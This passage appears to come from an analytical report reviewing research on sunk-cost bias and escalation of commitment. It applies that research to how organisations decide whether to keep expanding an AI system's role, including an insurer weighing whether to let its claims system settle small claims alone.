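| Short | 0.89 (15 samples) | −0.02 (4 samples) |
| Medium | 0.28 (10 samples) | 0.16 (10 samples) |
| Long | 0.27 (4 samples) | 0.71 (18 samples) |

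The fall in utilisation decisions fits the idea that people gradually write a payment off. The rise in progress decisions is harder to interpret, because a project that has run for longer has usually also taken more work and money, and Roth and colleagues say they can't separate these factors. Some of the groups are very small, and the grading involves judgement. They point out that four weeks is a long time after buying a €20 theatre ticket but a short time after investing €1 million.

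If an office pays in January for a year's use of an AI program and the pattern holds, managers will push staff hardest to use it in January and February, and by autumn the fee will hardly affect what anyone does. Use in the first weeks is therefore a poor guide to the program's quality. Monthly billing might keep the pressure going, since Gourville and Soman (as described by Roth and colleagues) found that health club members attended most right after each payment. The pressure may be a little weaker than the average of 0.58 if the fee covers unlimited use, as it did in the six flat-rate samples in the pool.

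A staged rollout should show the opposite pattern. Suppose a hospital pays to adapt its appointment letters to an AI system, then its referrals, then its waiting lists, with a fresh budget each time. Past spending would have little influence on the first extension and a good deal more on the third. If managers' ratings out of 100 again have a standard deviation of 20, the average effect of 0.44 adds about 9 points to their willingness to continue, and the long-gap figure of 0.71 adds about 14.

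Training in economics doesn't reliably reduce the sunk-cost effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs in their textbook and lectures that term. Twenty chose the more expensive trip, almost exactly the same share as among psychology students with or without an economics course. Only about a third of each group chose it, compared with more than half in the original experiment, so the question gives unstable results. In the pooled data, the average effect in utilisation decisions was 0.26 for people with a business background and 0.30 for others.

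For progress decisions the gap was much wider, at 0.17 against 0.64, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Roth and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies. They had expected training to help more with these decisions, because people recognise a project budget as an economic problem and may not see a holiday or a theatre ticket that way. A finance director might therefore judge the next stage of a rollout quite well and still insist that staff use the AI licences because the firm has paid for them. However, the evidence is too weak to count on the director judging even the rollout well.

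The makeup of the samples is another reason to hesitate before applying the average to managers. In progress decisions, the effect averaged 0.55 across the 46 student samples and −0.21, statistically indistinguishable from zero, across the 12 samples of other people. This gap also shrank when Roth and colleagues allowed for other differences. Only three samples in the whole collection tested non-students who knew economic decision-making well, the kind of people who decide on most rollouts.

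### Experiments that found little or nothing

Field experiments have mostly failed to find a sunk cost effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and reported in 2010 no consistent evidence that paying more led people to use more. Roth and colleagues reply that the solution keeps well, so buyers had no need to hurry, and that buyers in the field think less about the price than people who have just read it in a questionnaire. Both points are fair, but a clerk using an AI licence that head office paid for isn't thinking about its price either, so the field results may still apply to that case.

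Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list two more null results, for mosquito nets and for attendance at extra tutorials, but they also cite a study in Ecuador that found higher attendance at schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. Friedman and colleagues reported in 2007 on a computer game in which players paid from a limited budget to sail between islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

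These field experiments may have missed the effect because they varied the price through discounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues model a person who has a target in mind and cares more about each dollar below the target than about each dollar above it. In their model, someone who gets a discount is already above the target and has no shortfall to make up, so a bigger discount doesn't change how much they use the product. A price higher than expected can put a person below the target, and they then use the product more to get back to it.

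Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this with 1,806 Americans after registering their predictions. Participants bought a ticket to a paid task knowing that the price would be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 with equal probability, so the price gave no information about the task. They then counted zeros in strings of digits, for pay that fell as they went on, and stopped when they liked. Those who had paid $2.50 worked 1.1 minutes longer than those who had paid $0.50, compared with an overall average of just under 14 minutes. That difference is 0.09 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the average effect in the meta-analysis. The result is borderline significant in a one-sided test and somewhat firmer among participants who correctly remembered what they had been told. Paying more than expected did not have a reliably larger effect than paying less, so the study does not support the theory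 about discounts.

They then ran a field experiment on YouTube, where the sunk cost was time. Across 11,328 videos, a browser extension randomly let 410 users skip the advertisement before the video immediately, after the normal 5 seconds, or after 10 seconds. The 10-second wait made users sit through 6.8 more seconds of advertising than when they could skip immediately. If they had wanted to avoid wasting that time, they would have watched more of the video. They watched 1.9 seconds less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the share who left before the video began rose by 5.2 percentage points.

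Those departures aren't strictly evidence against a sunk-cost effect, because people who leave during an advertisement haven't yet spent all the time it requires. But they do show that requiring a lot of time upfront can drive people away before a sunk-cost effect could keep them there. Staff who face two days of setup before an AI tool is useful may never start.

### Companies that bought other companies

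The strongest evidence that sunk costs affect senior managers comes from takeovers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines American companies that bought another business with their own shares. In many such deals, the two sides fix the number of shares when they sign, and the deal closes about three and a half months later. Suppose the buyer promises 10 million shares worth $10 each. If a rising stock market raises the share price to $11 before the deal closes, the business costs $110 million instead of $100 million, for a reason unrelated to anyone's view of the business.

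The buyer's shares might also rise because of good news about the buyer, so Guenzel used only the unexpected movement of the whole market, adjusted for how closely the buyer's industry follows it:

change in cost = market movement × share of the price paid in stock × (deal value ÷ buyer's market value)

He compared 279 businesses that the buyers later sold off with 279 similar ones that they had not sold. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of cost changes reduced the rate of selling by 8 to 9 per cent. If 100 out of 1,000 such businesses would otherwise have been sold in a given year, this reduction would bring the number down to 91 or 92. A slump in the acquired business's industry had a much bigger influence, raising the rate by nearly half.

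Rising markets could have made the businesses more worth keeping, whatever they had cost. To check this, Guenzel looked at market movements before closing in deals that fixed the price in dollars, where they didn't change the cost, and at market movements after closing. Neither predicted whether the buyer later sold the business. The effect was also 30 to 50 per cent smaller once the chief executive who had made the deal had left, which is relevant to whether people are defending their own decisions.

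The effect is only 8 or 9 per cent, but the difference in past cost behind it is also small. In a deal paid entirely in shares, the gap between the quartiles was worth roughly 8.5 per cent of the price. Having paid the whole price may have a bigger influence than having paid slightly more, though the data don't show how much bigger. The extra cost is also unusual because the buyer hands over the same number of shares either way. However, it raises the price recorded in the accounts, which increases the loss the company has to report if it sells the business cheaply. Some chief executives may be trying to avoid reporting that loss rather than to avoid the feeling of waste.

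This is relevant to how slowly organisations give up an AI system, and much less to whether they grant it more authority. Guenzel also could not calculate what the delays cost, because he lacked the sale prices and cash flows.

### Imagined money, real money and a safe figure

*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) gives the most direct reason to distrust questionnaires. When people invested real money, a larger initial investment made them less likely to continue, but hypothetical scenarios still produced the usual sunk-cost effect. Negrini and colleagues suggest that aversion to risk or to losses can explain the reversal, since people who have just paid out a lot may not want to risk more. Prospect theory would predict the opposite for people who are behind.

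A scenario also makes the past payment hard to miss, because it is often one of only three or four facts given. Readers face no consequences for a wrong answer, and they fill the gaps with their own guesses, such as that a nearly finished plane must be worth something. Managers in a real rollout also have error reports, complaints and next year's budget to consider, and the original invoice may be two years old.

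The meta-analysis doesn't support this, however. In utilisation decisions, the average effect was 0.45 in scenarios and 0.79 in all other kinds of study, though the difference was not quite significant. In progress decisions, 58 of the 62 samples were scenarios, leaving only four others for comparison. The case for smaller effects with real stakes rests mainly on Negrini and colleagues and on the large experiments since 2010. These studies deserve more weight than their number suggests, because small studies can detect only large effects, and those that happen to find one are probably more likely to be published.

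For a subscription or a finished system, an effect of about 0.1 is a reasonable working assumption, and zero is possible. For a rollout in paid stages, it is safer to plan for a range of 0.1 to 0.5, using 0.5 as a stress test for the later stages. If a committee would approve half of all borderline handovers on their merits, an effect of 0.1 would raise that share to about 54%, and an effect of 0.5 would raise it to about 69%. Even with an effect of 0.5, we couldn't tell whether past spending caused any one approval. Guenzel, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton about Meta's continued spending on virtual reality after losses of more than $30 billion, says only that "maybe there's some element of sunk cost here."

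A business case needs an estimate in dollars rather than standard deviations, and the counting task allows a very rough conversion. The platform guaranteed participants at least $6.50 an hour, and at that rate the extra 1.1 minutes were worth about 12 cents. An additional $2 of sunk cost therefore led people to give up about 6 cents per dollar sunk, before subtracting what they earned in that time. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 13 cents. For the insurer that spent $900,000, 6 cents per dollar comes to about $54,000 and 13 cents to about $117,000, while returning the work was the better choice by only $70,000. However, the effect of a $2 ticket can't predict exactly how a board treats $900,000.

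## Checking whether the deciders are defending their own earlier choice

In Guenzel's study of takeovers, the purchase price had less influence once the chief executive who made the deal had left, which suggests that it matters who did the spending. The same could happen with AI, because the people who vote on the next handover often include the manager who chose the system. She may want to prove that she was right, like the system more than her colleagues do, or worry about how a reversal would look. To correct for her influence, an organisation has to know which of these reasons applies.

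### Two divisions and $20 million

The idea that people escalate to defend their own choices comes from Staw's 1976 experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. After reading ten years of sales and earnings figures, half of them had to give all of an extra $10 million in research and development money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, and briefly justify their choice in writing. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), who later gave a version of the task to a language model, report in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* that these students also put their names on each page to strengthen their sense of responsibility. The other half read that another executive had already made the first choice.

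The story then moved on five years. Some students learned that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown. Others learned the reverse. Staw decided which news each student got, so it didn't depend on how well the student had chosen. All the students then split another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

The students fell into four groups of about 60, depending on whether they had made the first choice or inherited it, and whether the results were good or bad. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports averages for the 119 students who had made the first choice. Those who got bad results put 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million, into the division they had chosen, while those who got good results put in 46.0 per cent, or about $9.2 million. Bad results made less difference among students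 who had inherited the choice, and they gave the failing division far less than the students who had chosen it.

The inherited groups are there because a struggling division may simply look as if it needs the money more. Anyone might give it extra for that reason, whoever had chosen it. The effect of defending one's own choice is what remains after subtracting this general reaction to bad news:

extra escalation = (own choice, bad − own choice, good) − (inherited, bad − inherited, good)

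The first bracket is 64.8 − 46.0 = 18.8 percentage points, or about $3.8 million. If the students who inherited the choice had shown the same gap, responsibility would have added nothing to the effect of the bad news.

Staw's explanation is self-justification, and *Vicarious entrapment* sets out the steps. A person invests in a goal, learns that the investment hasn't achieved it, and can't tell whether more money would help. People like to think well of themselves, and the bad news conflicts with that, causing a discomfort psychologists call dissonance. Investing more is a way to relieve it, since later success would show that the first decision was right. A student whose division did well has no failure to justify, and a student who inherited a failure can blame someone else. Only a student who personally chose the failing division has a reason to defend the choice, so the test of self-justification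 is how that group behaves.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which division would give the better return, so there was a case for funding either one. The students also couldn't keep the $20 million. The results therefore can't show that anyone made a bad investment or refused to stop. They can still show that who made the first choice affected the split, because students who had made it themselves saw the same kind of figures as students who had inherited it.

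### Attempts to repeat the result

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people who had made the original choice and then got bad results, the group that should have shown the strongest escalation. They found none. Some types of people cut the failing division's funding, and the others gave each division roughly the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues put the failing division's average share across the 96 participants at 46 per cent, nearly 19 points below Staw's figure.

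Armstrong and colleagues then ran the task themselves, using case materials from Staw but changing the spending from research to advertising. Of 79 MBA students, those who got bad results put 57.8 per cent of the money back into their first choice, and those who got good results put in 58.8 per cent. Six further comparisons, some about product design, brought the total to 365 people. The averages across all seven were 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones.

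Only two of the seven comparisons went in Staw's direction, and chance could easily account for both. Both used results covering five quarters instead of five years. Armstrong and colleagues had suspected that people might stay with a failing choice because they thought it hadn't had time to work, but a third quarterly comparison went the other way. That possible explanation matters for AI because the productivity J-curve gives a manager the same reason to dismiss early losses. If she dismisses them because she honestly expects a delay, she isn't defending her earlier choice, though she may be wrong about the delay.

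Every participant in these experiments had made the first choice, so Armstrong and colleagues tested only the first bracket of the formula. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tested all four groups, using a Polish translation of Staw's story and 365 participants. Participants gave more money to whichever division had done well, and having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. Białek and colleagues call the preference for successful projects consistent with Staw's result, but Staw found the opposite among people who had made the first choice themselves.

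They also considered whether their participants had treated the other executive's decision as their own. They describe a study by Olivola that gives some evidence that people do this. People in that study were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into making it. But if participants in both groups had felt responsible for the first decision, both groups should have favoured the failing division, and neither did.

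This is a serious failure to replicate, though it has weaknesses. The researchers left out the step in which students justify their first choice in writing, arguing that it makes people remember the case better and so confounds the test. But writing the justification may also be what commits students to their choice. The sponsor of an AI rollout has usually written a business case, which is closer to Staw's procedure. However, the MBA students in Armstrong and colleagues' first experiment wrote down their reasons and still didn't put more money into failures than into successes.

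Sample size is another problem. Białek and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size d of 0.26 when comparing one half of the sample with the other. The comparison between own and inherited choices after bad news uses only about half the participants, so by a rough calculation the effect would have to be around 0.4 for them to have the same chance of detecting it. They could have missed a modest tendency to defend one's own choices.

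More recent evidence is slightly more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports partial support for his findings on personal responsibility. The researchers preregistered the replication, meaning they fixed their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Białek and colleagues also list earlier mixed results, including a study in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not.

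*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that neither was necessary for it. In a working organisation, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found conditional support for reducing escalation by separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. These results make self-justification worth checking for, but they don't justify assuming that the person who chose an AI system is biased in its favour.

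### Perhaps the sponsor just likes the system

People usually favour the option they chose, while some of those who inherit a choice would have picked the other option. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that this difference in preference explains why people escalate commitment more to their own choices than to inherited ones.

Suppose that after a bad audit, managers who like an insurer's AI system rate the next handover at 70 out of 100, and managers who prefer human claims handlers rate it at 40. Neither group's rating depends on who bought the system. A committee that chose the system is made up of people who like it, so its average is 70. A committee that inherited the system is evenly divided, so its average is 55. Nobody on either committee is defending a past decision, but the 15-point gap between them looks like self-justification.

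Comparing people who have the same preference tests whether deciders are defending their own earlier choice. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that participants who favoured a course of action they had inherited reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had started it. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility for the original choice had no further effect.

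This is probably the best explanation of why the original chooser is keener than a random replacement, but it leaves part of Staw's result unexplained. Staw assigned the good or bad news, so his students had liked the division they picked regardless of which news they later got. Liking it can explain why they gave it more than other people did, but not why they gave it 18.8 points more after failure than after success. Self-justification does explain that gap, but Armstrong and colleagues looked for the gap seven times and didn't find it.

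Preference and self-justification are also hard to separate. If choosing a system makes a manager like it more, her preference comes partly from the choice, so controlling for preference also removes some of the effect of self-justification. To tell the two apart, an organisation would need to know how much she liked the system before she chose it.

A strong preference can also be justified. The manager may favour the system because she has watched it handle thousands of claims and knows that most of its errors come from one badly designed form. A colleague who arrives next month won't know this, so if the two disagree, the colleague may be the one who is wrong.

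### Looking reliable

Staw's students defended their choices on paper, as much to themselves as to anyone else. A manager in a real company also has to think about a board, a team and perhaps a press release. Researchers were slow to study these social pressures. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies to compare the causes of escalation and the theories behind them. They found strong evidence that having already spent more money and time is associated with more escalation. They also concluded that researchers had concentrated on the project's features and the decision-maker's psychology, and had neglected social and structural causes. Because there were so few studies of social causes to pool, a low rank for reputation in such a comparison would be weak evidence that reputation matters little.

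Later experiments have begun to fill the gap. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether other people reward someone who persists. They gave 429 Americans a story about a chief executive with a nearly finished product, much like Arkes and Blumer's story about an unfinished aircraft. Readers rated the executive's integrity and goodwill higher when he finished the product than when he abandoned it, with effect sizes of about 0.4. They rated his ability only slightly higher, and that difference could be due to chance. They also thought he was funnier, which suggests that part of the effect comes from a generally better impression of people who persist.

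In a second experiment, Dorison and colleagues used money to measure trust. Each of 602 participants received a small sum and could send any part of it to a person they believed had made the executive's decision. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60 per cent of their money to someone who had persisted and 47 per cent to someone who had stopped. This trust was partly justified, because in a third experiment people who persisted returned 35 per cent of the tripled money, compared with 31 per cent for those who stopped.

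Umphres (2020) found a similar pattern in a doctoral dissertation covering 2,754 Americans. People rated decision-makers who persisted after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, people thought less of those who put money into the same sort of project than of those who didn't, so they weren't just admiring boldness. The observers themselves showed a sunk-cost effect, which gives a manager who cares about their opinion a personal reason to act as though sunk costs matter, even if she knows they don't.

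Even if people are rewarded for persisting, they may not persist in order to get the reward. Dorison and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by telling some of the 1,589 participants that the other person would see their decision and others that it would stay private. Both groups were about equally likely to persist. The researchers suggest that people have already absorbed how others would judge them, so they act the same way in private. That is possible, but it makes the reputational account hard to test, and a simpler reading is that this audience didn't matter much to participants. The other person was also a stranger on the internet, a much weaker audience than a board that approved the budget.

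Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reaches a stronger conclusion. In three preregistered studies, people persisted to protect their reputations and relationships, especially when others had invested or commitment signalled reliability. Escalation weakened when there was no audience and no obligation to anyone. Mattei also found that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed. These findings conflict with Dorison and colleagues' third experiment, which found no audience effect. Relationships may explain some of the difference, because letting down a colleague who has put in months of work is worse than looking inconsistent to a stranger.

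An AI rollout usually creates obligations of that kind. At the insurer, clerks may have spent a year relabelling claims because the claims director told them it would be worth it. The chief executive may have told investors that AI would settle most small claims by the end of the year. Stopping would disappoint the clerks and embarrass the chief executive. The wish to avoid either outcome could lead people to favour the next handover even if they privately expect it to fail.

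### Telling the explanations apart in an AI rollout

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would change a sponsor's support for the next handover:

| What changes | If she is defending her judgement | If she likes the system | If she is protecting her reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone equally keen on the system, but with no part in choosing it, decides instead | Support falls | Support stays the same | Support falls, unless the new person has made the same promises |
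| She could stop without anyone knowing | Little change | Little change | Support falls |
| An audit brings bad news instead of good | Support may rise | Support holds or falls, but stays above a sceptic's | Support may rise if she has promised success |

Several motives may operate together in any one office, so the evidence there will be less clear than the expectations. However, a few questions can narrow down the motives. At the American insurer, the audit made returning the work to handlers the best option by $70,000, but the claims director still wants to let the system settle small claims alone.

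The insurer should look for the memo in which the claims director who sponsored the system compared it with its alternatives. If she already rated it far above them, her present enthusiasm may reflect that earlier preference. If she was lukewarm then and began to champion the system only after its errors came to light, self-justification is more likely. The insurer should also compare what she asked for after good and bad quarters. A sponsor who requests more authority for the system each time it disappoints is following the pattern Staw described, although the students he studied were allocating research money, not deciding how closely to supervise a system.

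**Would a newcomer approve the next step?** The insurer could give the costs and benefits of all three options to people who had no part in choosing the system, and ask for their answers in writing before they talk to the claims director. It is better to ask at least one AI enthusiast and one sceptic, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results mean that a single newcomer's answer may depend mainly on whether that person likes AI. If only the sceptic objects, the dispute is probably about how good the system is, and more data on its errors might settle it. If the enthusiast also wants to return the work, the claims director's support needs some other explanation.

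She should then have the chance to say what the newcomers have missed. If she explains about the badly designed form and they change their minds, she was right to disagree with them. If she adds only that the company has come too far to turn back, she has told them nothing new about the future. A newcomer's approval is weaker evidence than an objection, because people can feel bound by money and effort someone else put in, as they did with the cake. So the insurer should also ask the newcomers whether their answer would change if the system had cost a tenth as much.

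**Who loses face if it stops?** It may not be the claims director. The insurer should list who promised what, to whom, and which teams did extra work because of those promises. It can also ask each decision-maker for a confidential recommendation and compare it with what they say in the meeting. Someone who recommends stopping in private and expanding in public is probably protecting a reputation or a relationship. If the two answers match, concern for reputation could still be influencing both, because Dorison and colleagues suggest that people internalise the audience's judgement.

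If customers would leave because the insurer had reversed a well-publicised decision, the lost profit should be counted in the forward value of returning the work. The claims director's own embarrassment should be left out, however much it hurts. Reputation would be a good reason to go ahead only if the insurer expected the reversal to cost it more than that $70,000 in lost business.

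## Testing whether growing reliance on AI fits the pattern

Much of the evidence so far comes from students dividing imaginary budgets and from companies buying other companies. Software projects are closer to AI rollouts because in both, an organisation pays to fit its work to a computer system, and managers struggle to tell how much of the project remains.

### Software projects that auditors wanted to stop

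In 1992, California's Department of Social Services began building a statewide computer system for child support. Lockheed Martin was to finish it by September 1995 under a $75.5 million contract. The project soon went over budget, but the state continued it until November 1997, when its chief information officer cancelled it after $100 million of direct spending. Estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345 million.

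Keil, Mann and Rai describe this case in *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) and ask how common such projects are. They surveyed American information systems auditors, who see many projects and whose careers rarely depend on any one of them. About 70 per cent of the auditors, picked at random, got a questionnaire about a troubled project that kept receiving resources when the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. The others got one about a completed project that had gone so smoothly that the auditor never thought it should be stopped or redirected. Of the auditors surveyed, 579 (26 per cent) replied.

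The 361 most experienced auditors reported that an average of 1.92 of their last five projects (38 per cent) had escalated, and they put the share over their whole careers at 30 per cent. Escalation lasted 21 months on average. These figures depend on the auditors' judgement that a project deserved to stop. Firms may also send auditors mostly to projects already in trouble, which would make escalation look more common than it is. Keil and colleagues point out that the rates could also be too low, if firms that employ such auditors manage their projects better than most.

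Only 23 per cent of the escalated projects were completed and successful, compared with 84 per cent of the smooth ones. Among projects that went over budget, the average overrun was 156 per cent for escalated projects and 18 per cent for smooth ones. This comparison can't show how much harm persistence did, because the auditors chose the smooth projects for having gone well. Measuring that harm would require a third group of troubled projects that managers stopped promptly, which the survey didn't include. Nearly a quarter of the projects an auditor had wanted to stop or redirect turned out well, though some may have done so because managers eventually redirected them.

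Keil and colleagues then tested which of four theories best separated the escalated projects from the smooth ones: self-justification, prospect theory, agency theory, or approach-avoidance theory. Agency theory holds that managers continue because stopping would hurt them personally and their superiors can't see how badly the project is going. Approach-avoidance theory holds that people persist when the forces driving them to continue outweigh the reasons to stop. One such force is the completion effect, the motivation to finish that comes from being close to the end.

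The odds ratio in the table shows how many times higher the odds of escalation were when the auditor reported the behaviour. Each test also accounted for project size.

| Theory | Behaviour most strongly linked to escalation | Odds ratio | Escalated projects identified | Smooth projects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would embarrass the manager, or people saw the project as the manager's own | 3.6 | 84% | 40% |
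| Prospect theory | The manager cited past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 85% | 37% |
| Agency theory | The manager hid, distorted or put a positive spin on bad news | 7.3 | 78% | 72% |
| Approach-avoidance | The manager said the project had come too far, or was too near its end, to stop | 21.3 | 77% | 71% |

The completion effect best separated escalated projects from smooth ones, and did about as well on 80 projects the researchers had held back for checking. Talk of past investment was a poor warning sign because the test based on it wrongly classed 63 per cent of the smooth projects as escalated.

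This doesn't show that sunk costs matter less than being nearly finished. Keil and colleagues measured sunk costs with only one question. They dropped a second, about whether the manager felt there was "too much invested to quit", because the answers overlapped heavily with those about completion. People are also unlikely to say they have come too far to stop unless somebody has suggested stopping, which probably happened less often in the smooth projects. And the same auditor described both the manager's motives and how the project ended, in hindsight.

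The completion effect may still be important for AI. In the "90 per cent complete" syndrome, familiar to programmers, a project's reported progress climbs steadily to 90 per cent and then barely moves. Some projects have stayed at that figure for half their total duration. Similarly, an AI system that settles nine claims in ten correctly can seem nearly ready to work alone, although the remaining tenth may contain the hardest cases. A manager who continues because only that tenth remains would have the same reason to continue even if the system had been free.

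### Why computer projects may be worse

In *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, Keil and Wang pooled 20 experiments that varied how much had already been invested in a project. They found that sunk costs had a large effect, which was stronger in scenarios about information technology than in scenarios about other projects. They suggest this is because software is intangible, so people can't easily judge how much of the work is complete and may believe they have already done most of the spending.

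This is a reason to expect AI projects to be at the upper end of the range, but not a strong one. The experiments were role-playing exercises, and Roth and colleagues' larger collection showed a smaller average effect. The stories about computer projects may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to technology, such as how close the project was to being finished.

A project's name can also affect whether people continue with it. *The Effect of Project Names on Escalation of Commitment* (Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, positive names gave people warmer feelings about a failing information systems project and made them more willing to continue it. In the second, technological names had this effect only on people who were already keen on new technology, while others reacted against the names. An insurer whose claims system has an inspiring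 name could call it "the current system" in the papers for the next vote.

### What would count as escalation with AI

Research on escalation looks at how people respond to bad news about a project, such as a division's losses or a rival's better plane. Many offices, however, hand more work to AI after a trial has saved time and reduced errors. Expanding its use in response to those results is ordinary learning, even if the office has also spent a lot on the system. Mixed results are harder to classify, because when a system is faster but less accurate than the staff, both its supporters and its critics can cite evidence.

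Growing use has other possible causes, and each should produce a different pattern. If use is growing because the systems are getting better, it should rise about as fast in offices that spent little on adaptation as in offices that spent a lot. If the cause is habit, people should keep using even a tool they got free, and a break such as a week-long outage may make them reconsider. If staff are following instructions, use should jump when managers give the order and fall when they withdraw it.

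Escalation explains growing reliance on AI only if decision-makers kept or expanded a system after hearing that it was failing, even though another option, such as returning the work to people, had a higher expected future value given what they knew at the time. To attribute this to sunk costs in particular, researchers would also have to show that offices that had spent more on the system persisted more than similar offices that had spent less. Figures showing that AI use is rising don't establish any of this.

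Requiring that the deciders hear the bad news is stricter than the requirement in the auditors' survey. Keil and colleagues count a project as escalated if the bad news exists somewhere in the organisation, even if the person in charge never hears it. They describe a "mum effect", in which staff hide problems from their superiors, and a "deaf effect", in which superiors hear of problems and ignore them. With AI, the team that runs the system often keeps the error logs. A claims director who never sees those logs may expand a failing system in good faith, and the remedy is to show them to her.

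### What people do when an AI system makes mistakes

On average, people seem to value an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool make one, three or five errors in generating diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it to earn a reward. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, a drop of a little over a fifth from one error to five. Participants had no past investment in the tool to protect, so this result is best seen as a baseline. Escalation would mean that people who had invested in the tool cut their bids by less, or raised them.

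Some software students relied more on AI when it failed them. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester in which teams designed and built a web application. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held four 90-minute group discussions with eight of the 16 teams.

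Many students didn't know the programming tools the project required, and the first deadlines were tight. Some let AI set up the basic structure of their app and accepted code they couldn't follow. When the moderator asked what students did with AI answers they couldn't check, one replied, "Cross your fingers." Those who had accepted such code later ran into bugs they couldn't fix, and they often asked AI for another fix instead of figuring out how the code worked. One student described making a change, getting a new error, and not knowing whether the goal was closer or further away.

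This resembles escalation because trouble led to more reliance, but it may have been a sensible response to a bad position. When a deadline is close, another AI repair may be the quickest way for a student who doesn't understand the code to get the program running. Earlier reliance had made it harder to stop using AI, just as the biased handover did for the insurer that lost its experienced handlers. If another student who inherited the same baffling code from a different team would also have asked AI to fix it, the first student's past effort doesn't explain the decision.

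The students' behavior later in the course also fits poorly with sunk costs as the main cause. By the second half, they had put more work into their AI-written code, so a sunk-cost effect should have strengthened. But some of them took back control, for example by having the AI work in small steps they could test or by editing its plans before it wrote any code. They credited looser deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI. Cassee and colleagues deliberately didn't count how many students grew more reliant and how many took back control, and they had no comparison group working without AI, so the study can suggest how reliance deepens but not how often it does.

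### Beliefs that change too slowly

People can also rely on a failing system for too long because they learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. Unknown to them, the assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning trips and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

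The researchers compared these changes in belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Each new result should move a person's estimate by:

change = (result − current estimate) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of results seen so far, including the new one, and n is the number of past results the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose a user starts out believing the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, that belief is worth nine past results, and the first result is an error. The user's estimate should fall by 0.80 ÷ 10, or 8 percentage points. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by only about half as much as they should have under the formula, so this user's estimate would fall by about 4 points.

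The gap can be large enough to change a decision. After five errors in ten answers, the formula would take this user from 80 to about 64 per cent, while someone learning at half speed would still be at about 72. If both would take the work back below 70 per cent, the slower learner keeps delegating after the other has stopped. The slower learner has spent nothing and has no choice to defend, but an observer could mistake the continued delegation for escalation.

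Slow learning also delays people from relying more on AI after good results, so it doesn't by itself favour greater reliance. If self-justification were at work, people should learn more slowly from the AI's errors than from its successes. The main estimate from Biswas and colleagues combines learning from errors and successes, so it can't show whether this happens.

Their other main result may better explain why handovers spread. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher, although the tasks were different. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since a system that does one job well is probably somewhat more likely to do another well, though Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. But if an AI sorts an office's post almost perfectly, managers may easily expect too much of it when it starts settling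 claims. Reminding them to ignore sunk costs wouldn't correct that mistake, because it would come from the AI's success at an easier job.

### A month of conversations

In the largest of these studies, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people for 28 days. Participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose an AI for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

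The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those who discussed personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed non-personal topics. If spending time with AI every day were enough to create a commitment, preference should have risen in the last group too. This isn't conclusive, because that group used AI for a different purpose from the one in the question, but it suggests that what people experienced mattered more than the time they put in.

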